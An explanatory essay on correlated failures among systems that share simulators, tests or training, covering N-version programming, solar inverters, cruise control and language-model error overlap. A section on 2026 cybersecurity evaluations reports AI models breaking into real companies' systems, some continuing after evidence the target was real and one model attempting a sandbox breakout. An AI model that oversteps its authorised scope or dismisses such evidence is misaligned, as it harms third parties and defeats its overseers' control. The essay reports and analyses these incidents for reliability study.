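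Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Since the total is 429, at least 416 of those inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. All 48 programs shared that specification, much as 48 driving policies might share a simulator.

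Three-program votes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller gain than the students' programs achieved. The average is again misleading, because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, while the other 5,452 must each have failed on about 416 of the 429 inputs. These totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a fault, so that θ is close to 0.4 on roughly 0.04% of all inputs and close to zero elsewhere. A group that includes at least two of those programs gets little or no benefit from voting on the inputs that trigger the fault.

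Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested more varied problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collecting solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve language models in five programming languages. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions in a group came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or prompt, so changing the process helps only if it changes where failures occur.

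### What shared testing does to the overlap

Fixing the faults that tests reveal makes each version of a program more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse, which affects how much their remaining failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

Suppose two driving systems each fail in 0.1% of situations. Nine-tenths of each system's failures come from its own private faults, and one-tenth come from an error in the simulator that both companies use for training and testing. If simulated tests eliminate all the private faults but miss the shared one, each system's failure rate falls to 0.01%, which makes the roads safer. But the probability that both systems fail together hardly changes, and every remaining failure of one system is also a failure of the other.

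More testing can't easily establish that two systems fail independently either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, because it would take an impractical number of tests.

### The same average and a much worse day

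Suppose ten companies run driverless taxis in one city, and each fleet has a 1% chance of stopping on any given day. The stoppages might have unrelated causes, or all ten companies might have trained their driving software in the same flawed simulator, so that a single kind of event stops every fleet at once.

| Fleets stopped that day | Unrelated causes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% of days | 99% of days |
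| One | 9.1% of days | Never |
| Two to nine | 0.4% of days | Never |
| All ten | 1 day in 10²⁰ | 1% of days |

In both cities, each fleet loses 3.65 days a year, for a total of 36.5 fleet-days. A regulator who examined one company's record could not tell which city the company was in. The common cause is better by one measure, since at least one fleet is down on only 1% of days instead of nearly 10%. But on three or four days a year it leaves the city with no driverless taxis, which would essentially never happen with unrelated causes.

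Whether this is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of stopped fleets. If ten stopped fleets do exactly ten times as much harm as one, the two cities are equally badly off. If passengers can easily switch to another company when one stops, but have nowhere to go when all ten do, the harm grows faster than the number of stopped fleets. If it grew with the square of that number, the city whose fleets share a common cause of failure would suffer about nine times as much harm on average.

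The common cause can stop all ten fleets together even if it explains few of their stoppages. If it accounts for one-tenth of each fleet's stoppages and private causes account for the rest, all ten stop together on one day in a thousand, or about once every 2.7 years. A company looking for its main source of trouble would reasonably start with the private causes.

### Errors that add up

Many controllers are slightly wrong all the time instead of occasionally failing. If each power inverter delivers a little more or less power than it should, the errors add up on the grid, and the risk to the grid depends on how far their sum is likely to stray from zero.

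Let there be *N* units, each with an error of standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two units. The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* individual variances, σ² each, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total}) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2 = N\sigma^2\,(1+(N-1)\rho)$$

With 100 units and a typical error of 1 MW each, the total error has a standard deviation of 10 MW if the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel out. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 71 MW.

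| Correlation between any two units | Standard deviation of the total error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW |
| 0.01 | 14 MW |
| 0.1 | 33 MW |
| 0.5 | 71 MW |
| 1 | 100 MW |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect by comparing two units, increases the standard deviation by 41% because there are so many pairs of units. The effect grows with the number of units. With 10,000 units and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 7,070 MW, compared with 100 MW for independent errors.

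ρ can be read as the share of each unit's error variance that comes from a common source, such as a mistake in the grid model that every manufacturer used for training. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) applies this reasoning to farms that follow advice from machine-learning models. As the number of farms grows, their individual errors average out, but the errors they share through a model do not.

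Belgaid then calculated what would happen if farms in five Moroccan cereal systems used a mixture of up to three models instead of all relying on the most accurate one. The modelled loss fell by 11% to 42% when the errors shared by farms using the same model were independent across models. There was no material benefit when the correlation between models was 0.95. Belgaid assumed the size of the shared error and the loss caused by the combined error, so these percentages aren't predictions of what real farmers would gain.

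The formula also leaves out feedback. When inverters respond to the same grid voltage, they change it, so one unit's error can enlarge or reduce the next one's. Adding up the errors therefore gives only a first estimate of their combined effect.

### When joint failure matters

Joint failure adds harm when the systems depend on each other in some way.

#### Systems that back each other up

If either of two systems can prevent an accident, an accident happens only when both fail. With the earlier figures, a designer who assumed independence would expect an accident in one situation in a million, but the actual rate would be one in ten thousand. A majority vote among three such systems would fail in 0.00028 of situations, only about 3.6 times less often than a single system.

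Adding more systems may not solve the problem. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, each program fails in 0.0002 of cases and difficulty varies moderately between cases. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took a vote among 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. In situations where more than half of all systems fail, voting makes matters worse. If 90% of policies learn to take the tight merge, a majority vote of three policies will approve it 97% of the time.

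A safety filter is also a backup, but if it uses IDM to predict the following car, it will approve the tight merge for the same reason the policy chose it.

Disagreement between two systems can be useful if the machine has a safe way to respond. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnects the control system for the slats and flaps, and backup procedures let the aircraft continue safely. A car halfway through a merge has no comparable safe state to switch to. Even where a safe response exists, the check fails if both programs make the same mistake at the same time, because matching wrong answers raise no alarm.

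Switching to another provider when one fails gives customers little protection if every provider's model learned from the same incomplete data. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for the probability of such a gap, which also applies to driving data. Suppose a rare manoeuvre appears in one recorded clip in a thousand, and a developer trains on 1,000 clips drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows it. If ten developers share the dataset, the chance that all ten lack an example is also 37%, but if each records its own 1,000 clips, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

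#### Systems that meet each other

The difficulty function does not cover two cars that each expect the other to give way, because the cars create that situation together. Each car could rarely fail when driving among humans.

These encounters also become common much faster than the cars do. If 10% of the cars on a motorway expect others to yield, and traffic mixes at random, both cars will be of that kind in about 1% of merges. If 50% of cars do, the figure rises to 25%, so a small trial fleet would reveal very little about the problem. Risky encounters become more common when companies share a counterpart model. If two companies each had 10% of the cars, 2% of merges would be between cars of the same make, but if both makes had learned the same habit, 4% of merges would involve two cars that have it.

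#### Systems that share a trigger or a resource

A shared trigger, such as a storm or a software update to other vehicles, brings together failures that would otherwise be spread over time. Developers then have no chance to learn from the first failure and correct the other systems before they fail too.

Simultaneous failures are worse when the systems depend on a common resource. Ten stopped fleets may all need the same tow trucks and block the same streets. On a power grid, the resource is the spare capacity the operator keeps to cover errors. An operator who assumed that the 100 units' errors were independent might keep 30 MW in reserve, which is three standard deviations of the total error, and expect it to be insufficient well under 1% of the time. If the correlation between any two units' errors is 0.5 and the total error follows a bell curve, it will exceed 30 MW in one direction or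 the other about two-thirds of the time.

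## Has it already happened?

Nobody has documented a case in which rival developers trained in the same flawed simulator and their products then failed together in use, but parts of that sequence have happened. In 2026, AI models from rival laboratories attacked the same real website during tests that one firm ran. Solar plants in California and Texas have cut their output together in ways that grid planners' models did not predict. Cars from different makers, using commercial cruise control, have slowed more than the car ahead. In each case, something other than a shared model could explain much of what happened.

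### Four AI laboratories and one testing firm

Irregular is a security company that AI laboratories hire to test how well their unreleased models can break into computer systems. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a software agent gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from a simulated company's network. The laboratories switch off some of their safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. The agent's counterpart is the simulated company, which Irregular supplied to several competing laboratories.

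One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a name for the employee's company and did not notice that a little-known real domain had the same name. The model's instructions included the simulated company's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation. But the machines had internet access that Irregular had not meant to provide. In a handful of runs, models went to the real site, got in and reached a production database.

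OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. Both laboratories' models were told that they had no internet access, so they had reason to treat everything within reach as part of the exercise. Irregular confirms that this incident involved several of its customers and that different models targeted the domain.

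#### What each laboratory disclosed

| Laboratory | Model | Outside organisations entered | Did the matching name play a part? | What the model did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | One, in four runs | Yes | Continued |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | One security company, with effects on 15 systems in all | No | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
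| Anthropic | Internal research model | One | No | Stopped |
| OpenAI | Not named | One | Yes | Not stated |
| Meta | Not named by Meta | One | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Gemini | Three | In at least one case | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Meta disclosed the least. Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson telling CNN on August 5, 2026 that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta compared the case to those at other laboratories, but the quoted statement does not establish that its model attacked the same site as theirs.

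According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), Meta did not specify the model, and The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1. The Information's report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed person who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. However, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) presents the model's name as part of Meta's own disclosure.

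Google confirmed its case on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and web searches for that name led the model to the other two. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because Gemini had stopped by itself and the company's safety checks had worked as intended.

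#### One issue or several

Irregular says that all the public disclosures refer to one underlying issue from a single scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because its three incidents occurred in three different fictional scenarios. The matching name caused only one of them. All three required the open internet connection, and Irregular itself attributes most of the problems to internet access controls in its post. The laboratories therefore shared two errors, a bad name in one scenario and an open connection in several.

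Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the chance that a new domain appears after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to recheck its scenarios continuously would directly address only the last of these. Irregular's post doesn't give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how far the errors spread.

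Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls were not set up as intended. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to check each environment.

#### How rare the failures were

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six involved the site with the matching name. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

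In September, Anthropic disclosed a January incident that its figure had left out, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its review had missed a set of test sessions, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

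Both rates are averages over many tests, so they understate the failure rate in a scenario where failures are concentrated. Suppose 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had used the scenario with the matching name. Four failures would then be 0.4% of those runs, nearly a hundred times the overall rate. Neither company has published the number of runs in that scenario, so the real figure is unknown. The difficulty function describes this kind of concentration.

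#### The models that continued and the one that stopped

Anthropic's three models had the same false information about internet access, but they responded differently to evidence against it. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

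Mythos 5 noted early that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed the concern, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The internal research model had already entered a real company's system when it found that the system had no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

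Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Each model was in a different scenario, and the one that stopped may have found clearer evidence. Gemini, which Google says stopped, is a closer comparison with Opus 4.7 because both entered a company whose name matched a fictional target, but this is Google's account of its own model. Still, the difference between models is evidence that one flaw in a shared environment does not always produce the same behaviour.

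In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had also identified two recurring faults in the models: a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

#### Shared tests, separate training

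The sharing in this case was in testing, not training. Google's security chief called Irregular a "training partner" in a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, but referred to the firm's "testing processes" in the same sentence. The laboratories and Irregular describe evaluations of models that the laboratories had trained separately.

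The case shows that rival developers can share an environment, that the environment can be wrong, and that models from different companies can go wrong at the same point in it. It doesn't show that any model learned an error from Irregular's simulation. The harm came from the test itself, not from a product that had passed it.

Models from several laboratories could also have picked up a common weakness from similar training environments, perhaps bought from the same vendor, but no laboratory has reported evidence of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests how such a weakness might arise inside one company. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with flaws it could use to cheat. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

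Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute offer a partial comparison, since the institute built its own environment and deliberately gave models internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Irregular's errors explain why several models ended up at the same website, but they do not fully explain why models overstep, since models from rival laboratories can evidently do so in environments built by different organisations.

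Irregular also notes that the website lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could have broken in. The joint break-ins are therefore weak evidence that the models share a distinctive weakness.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that faults are easier to remove when they have a single origin. This one was quicker to remove for that reason, although it had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents in the July disclosure date from April and Google's from May, and neither laboratory reported a problem with the environment at the time. Anthropic found the open connection in late July and told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it tests.

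### Solar plants that dropped out together

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. Its control software measures the grid's voltage and determines how much current to supply and when to disconnect. Grid planners simulate short circuits to see which power plants would keep running, which requires a model of each plant. These are counterpart models because they stand in for the inverters that the rest of the grid has to work with.

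On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California reached an important group of transmission lines and caused 15 short circuits. Four of them made solar plants lose a significant amount of output, nearly 1,200 MW in the worst case. The plants' inverters had reduced their output or disconnected by themselves, even though the short circuits had not cut any of the plants off from the grid.

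The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated in *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). It found two main causes:

- About 700 MW disconnected because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz. The true frequency never went below about 59.9 Hz. A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage wave, and software that estimates frequency from a very short stretch of the wave can misread the distortion as a collapse.
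- About 450 MW came from momentary cessation, a setting that makes an inverter stop supplying current while the voltage is too far from normal.

A common standard probably contributed to both. NERC's protection standard set limits within which a plant must stay connected, and it allowed plants in the western grid to disconnect immediately at 57 Hz. NERC found that parts of the industry had misread the standard as requiring equipment to disconnect outside those limits, when it only allowed this. Different companies could therefore choose the same bad setting without sharing a simulator.

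NERC's June 2017 alert to the industry stopped the false frequency readings, which did not recur when the Canyon 2 fire caused similar short circuits that October. Solar plants still lost about 900 MW, partly because inverters shared other errors, such as disconnecting on very brief spikes in voltage.

#### Odessa, twice

On May 9, 2021, a short circuit at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, led to a loss of 1,112 MW of solar power, 36 MW of wind power and 192 MW at the gas plant. Some of the affected plants were up to 200 miles away. On June 4, 2022, a fault in the same area led to the loss of 1,711 MW of solar power and 844 MW from conventional plants. The combined loss of 2,555 MW came close to the 2,750 MW that the Texas grid plans to withstand. NERC and its Texas regional body investigated both events in joint reports and attributed the solar losses as follows:

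| Cause of the solar loss | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter lost track of the grid's voltage wave | 389 MW | – |
| Voltage too high at the inverter | 269 MW | 295 MW |
| Voltage too high on the plant's internal lines | 147 MW | – |
| Momentary cessation or wrong settings for riding through a fault | 153 MW | 265 MW |
| Current too high at the inverter | – | 459 MW |
| Sudden shift in the voltage wave, misread as a disconnected grid | – | 385 MW |
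| Imbalance on the inverter's direct-current side | – | 211 MW |
| Other or unknown | 154 MW | 96 MW |

The largest cause in 2021 does not appear in 2022, and the two largest causes in 2022 do not appear in 2021, so one faulty line of code cannot explain the pattern. Some of Knight and Leveson's programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

The plants did share a weakness in their testing. Planners normally study large grids with simulations that represent voltage by a smoothed value, updated every few thousandths of a second, and assume that the three phases of the alternating current stay balanced. Many of the inverters disconnected because of details within a single cycle, which these simulations leave out. NERC concluded that such simulations could not represent most of the causes at Odessa. More detailed electromagnetic transient simulations could, if the plant's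 model included the inverter's real protective functions. NERC also found that plant owners had often supplied models that did not match their installed equipment.

Better parameter values would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. Even if a plant's owner had supplied an accurate model of the usual type, the study would still have missed a disconnection caused by a spike lasting a few thousandths of a second. Such studies can find and remove many of the faults they can represent, so the faults that remain tend to be those that every study misses. Shared testing can thus leave very different products with failures in the same situations.

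#### Rules and alerts up to 2026

NERC issued further alerts on inverter settings and performance in 2018 and 2023, and on the quality of plant models in 2024. In May 2025 it issued a highest-level alert that set out essential actions on performance and modelling and required the companies concerned to report back. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, had already ordered NERC in October 2023 to write new mandatory standards for solar, wind and battery plants. The commission cited at least 12 events between 2016 and 2022, with an average loss of about 1,000 MW.

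The order set deadlines of November 2024 for standards on how plants must perform during disturbances and record them, November 2025 for standards on sharing data and validating models, and November 2026 for standards on planning and operational studies. In July 2025 the commission approved a standard that requires these plants to stay connected through specified disturbances. NERC also extended its registration to smaller plants, with a deadline of May 2026. The false frequency readings were corrected within months of the Blue Cut fire, but a binding fault ride-through rule designed for this kind of plant took about nine years.

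#### What else could explain the losses

A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area, so every nearby plant experiences the disturbance at once. This explains why the failures were simultaneous, but not why the inverters couldn't handle the dip, because a plant with suitable settings can keep supplying current through one. Shared equipment is another likely factor, since plants that buy the same model of inverter also get the same factory settings.

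NERC's reports clearly show the consequences of systems failing together and how one type of study can give many companies the same false confidence. They give no direct evidence that a learned policy picks up errors from its simulator, because inverter manufacturers wrote most of this protective software by hand and the reports do not attribute the failures to training in a simulator.

### Cruise control that makes slowdowns worse

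Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen gap to the car ahead, using radar or cameras to measure distance and speed. A line of such cars is called string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Suppose the first car slows by 2 m/s and each following car slows by 20% more than the one ahead. The tenth car behind the leader then slows by about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h. A test of a single pair of cars would have shown nothing alarming, because each car slows only slightly more than the one ahead.

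Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* They drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers behind a lead car that changed its speed, collecting data over more than 1,200 miles. They then fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and calculated that, for all seven, a line of such cars would amplify a disturbance. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using a 2015 luxury electric car, found instability at both the shortest and the longest following distance, although lines of moderate size still damped some disturbances.

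Other researchers tested lines of real cars instead of extrapolating from pairs. In *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2019), Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km and concluded that the systems were not suitable for lines of more than three or four vehicles. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control on motorway traffic* (2021), Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues tested ten commercial cars and again found that disturbances grew. This evidence is stronger than the nuPlan comparisons in that the cars are real products from competing companies. But the researchers measured only the cars' responses and could not see how the manufacturers had developed or tested the controllers.

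#### What the standard test leaves out

ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, sets limits on following gaps and braking, and specifies tests. The time gap to the car ahead must not fall below 0.8 s in steady following, and the driver must be able to choose at least one setting between 1.5 s and 2.2 s. The tests check whether the system detects a vehicle at the required range, picks out the right vehicle when there are two ahead, and keeps following in a bend. They involve only one car with cruise control, so they don't measure whether a line of such cars amplifies a disturbance.

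The shared test scenarios in ISO 15622 do not include a line of cars, so any manufacturer that relied on them alone would have missed the instability. Manufacturers may well run other tests, though, and no public evidence shows that they would have designed their systems differently if the standard had included a line of cars. The case does show that separately developed controllers can have the same weakness, and that its effects are worse when cars with these controllers follow one another. One car with cruise control among human drivers adds a little to a slowdown, but ten in a row can bring the last one to a halt.

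Physics and customers' preferences alone may explain the common weakness. Sensors take time to confirm that the car ahead has slowed, and the engine and brakes take time to respond. In a widely used textbook model of cruise control, a line of cars is stable only if the time gap is at least twice the lag in the car's response, so a lag of 1 s would require a gap of at least 2 s. Drivers often dislike long gaps, because other cars move into them, and harsh corrections make the ride uncomfortable. Every manufacturer faces these constraints, so each could choose a short gap and a gentle response, and end up with an unstable system. Carmakers also buy radar units and control software from a small number of suppliers, which could make their systems similar.

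*Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* (Milanés and Shladover, 2014) supports this explanation with an experiment that compared a factory-installed system with an experimental one on four cars of the same model. The factory system amplified speed changes along the line. The experimental system also received data by radio from the cars ahead, which reduced the delay, and it damped the changes even at shorter gaps. Carmakers sold the unstable systems even though engineers had studied string stability since at least the 1970s and their models had long been able to predict this failure.

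## How can a shared blind spot be found before deployment?

Grid operators learned about the solar plants' shared weaknesses from real short circuits. To find such a weakness earlier, a tester can give several developers' systems the same test items and check whether they fail together more often than chance would predict. A developer with only one system can repeat its tests in a different simulator and see which results change. Either method can miss a blind spot that the other systems or simulators also have.

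### Counting the errors that two systems share

The simplest statistic is the share of items on which both systems fail. A share well above what we would expect if the systems failed independently suggests that something links the failures.

Counting how often two systems get the same result, right or wrong, can be misleading. Two systems that are each right 99% of the time get the same result on at least 98% of items, even if their errors never coincide. Chance-corrected measures allow for this:

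$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the systems' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected agreement by chance is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time would therefore agree on 68% of items. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means their results are identical.

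This version of κ ignores how a system fails. A car that brakes too late and a car that swerves off the road have both failed, but probably for different reasons. Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, a chance-corrected measure for language models that treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), CAPA also accounts for the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer.

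Language models are the best-documented case of agreement between separately built systems, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, which is a simpler statistic than CAPA. They applied it to two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

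| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models pick wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than random choice would predict. But random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two models with nothing in common could both choose the most tempting one.

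Some of the variation between pairs is harder to explain that way. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across different companies and architectures. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, or all but about four of roughly 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A tester who found that pattern in two driving systems would have good reason to ask the developers what the systems share.

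Shared errors also weaken automated grading. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A company that uses a language model to judge recordings of its own software agent has the same problem if the judge and the agent share errors.

### The choice of baseline

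Suppose half of the test scenes are easy and half are hard. Two driving systems never fail in the easy half, and each fails in 40% of the hard half, independently of the other. Each system therefore fails in 20% of all scenes, so a tester who assumes independence expects both to fail in 4%. Both actually fail in 40% × 40% = 16% of the hard scenes, which is 8% of all scenes and twice the expected rate. κ is 0.25, although the systems have no common cause of failure except difficulty.

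Within the hard half, the expected and observed joint failure rates are both 16%, so the excess, which comes from the variance of the difficulty function, disappears if the tester knows which scenes are hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to the work on language models. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) They reanalysed results from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In this method, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

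$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where θ*ⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is higher for easier questions, *aᵢ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. (This θ is unrelated to the difficulty function.) Excess correlation is whatever agreement remains after this formula has made its predictions.

Without the difficulty term, most models looked strongly correlated, as earlier work had found. Adding it substantially reduced the correlations on both leaderboards and made some slightly negative.

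But a baseline with enough parameters can account for any correlation. With three systems, there are eight possible patterns of success and failure on an item. If the baseline treats each pattern as its own type of item, every system's result within a type is certain, and no correlation is left. Jo and colleagues prove this for any number of systems. They recommend that testers decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement the baseline may explain, and then check whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

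For the merging car, the baseline should allow for the expected agreement that comes from a short ramp or low sun. The tester is looking for agreement that comes from training among simulated followers with no reaction time, but both kinds can produce exactly the same test results.

### When the simulator creates the difficulty

Testers usually can't observe a test item's difficulty directly, so they infer it from how many systems fail the item. If every system has the same flaw, the items that trigger the flaw seem difficult.

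Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. When the researchers analysed the random forests alone, they found no excess correlation, because the method had classed many items as very easy or very hard. They found excess correlation among the random forests only after adding the other kinds of model. OpenAI's models on HELM also seemed independent of one another until models from other companies were added.

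Suppose the two driving systems that both fail in 8% of scenes were trained among Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars, and the hard half of the scenes consists of merges with gaps between 7 m and 16 m. The counts and the result of adjusting for difficulty are the same as before, but now the simulator causes the shared failures. Adjusting for difficulty therefore can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. The within-task adjustment in Yao and colleagues' EBench comparison has the same weakness.

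A tester can partly avoid the problem by judging difficulty from something other than the systems' own results. If competent human drivers handle the 12 m merge safely by waiting for a longer gap, the scene isn't hard in the relevant sense, no matter how many automated systems fail it. The tester can also include systems from developers who used a different simulator, as the next experiment does systematically.

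### Crossing developers with simulators

Ten developers could each train one controller in simulator A and another in simulator B, keeping their own sensors, reward and training method the same for both. A tester could then run all 20 controllers on 1,000 real scenes and count how often each pair fails in the same scene.

Suppose 100 of the scenes are hard for every controller, and each controller fails in 40% of them. A flaw in simulator A makes its controllers fail in 40% of another 50 scenes, and a flaw in simulator B does the same to its controllers in a different 50. Each controller then fails in 60 scenes on average.

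| Pairs of controllers | Number of pairs | Average joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers, same simulator | 90 | 24 |
| Different developers, different simulators | 90 | 16 |
| Any pair, if failures were independent | – | 3.6 |

Sharing a simulator caused eight joint failures, the difference between 24 and 16. A comparison with independence would attribute about 20 to sharing. A tester who had only the controllers from simulator A and adjusted for difficulty would expect 24 joint failures, find 24, and conclude that sharing had no effect. Each of the remaining ten pairs consists of two controllers from the same developer, so these pairs show how much a developer's own habits contribute.

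The comparison works because both groups of pairs face the same 1,000 scenes, so difficulty that affects everyone cancels out. In terms of the two difficulty functions, the average for pairs that share a simulator minus the average for pairs that don't is

$$\frac{E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]}{2} - E[\theta_A\theta_B] = \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2\right]$$

Here the two functions differ by 0.4 in a tenth of the scenes, which gives ½ × 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.008, or eight scenes in 1,000. The right-hand side is also positive if simulator B is worse than A everywhere, so the tester should check which scenes the failures fall in as well as the totals.

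The design also requires test scenes from outside both simulators, since a test in simulator A would hide A's flaw. The simulators need different counterpart models too. If both use IDM traffic, the controllers from A and B will share the same error, and comparing the two groups of pairs will not reveal it. A simpler version would keep one simulator and change only its traffic, which would isolate the effect of the counterpart model.

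It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment. The merging study with randomized traffic varied the traffic in both training and testing, but one team built all the policies and tested them in simulation. The nuPlan comparisons included planners from many teams but varied the traffic only in testing. EBench counted joint failures for two policies trained on the same demonstrations. Academic groups could combine these parts using planners whose training code is public. Companies would find it harder, because each would have to train a second controller in an unfamiliar simulator and let an outsider compare its failures with its rivals'.

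### Running the same controller in another simulator

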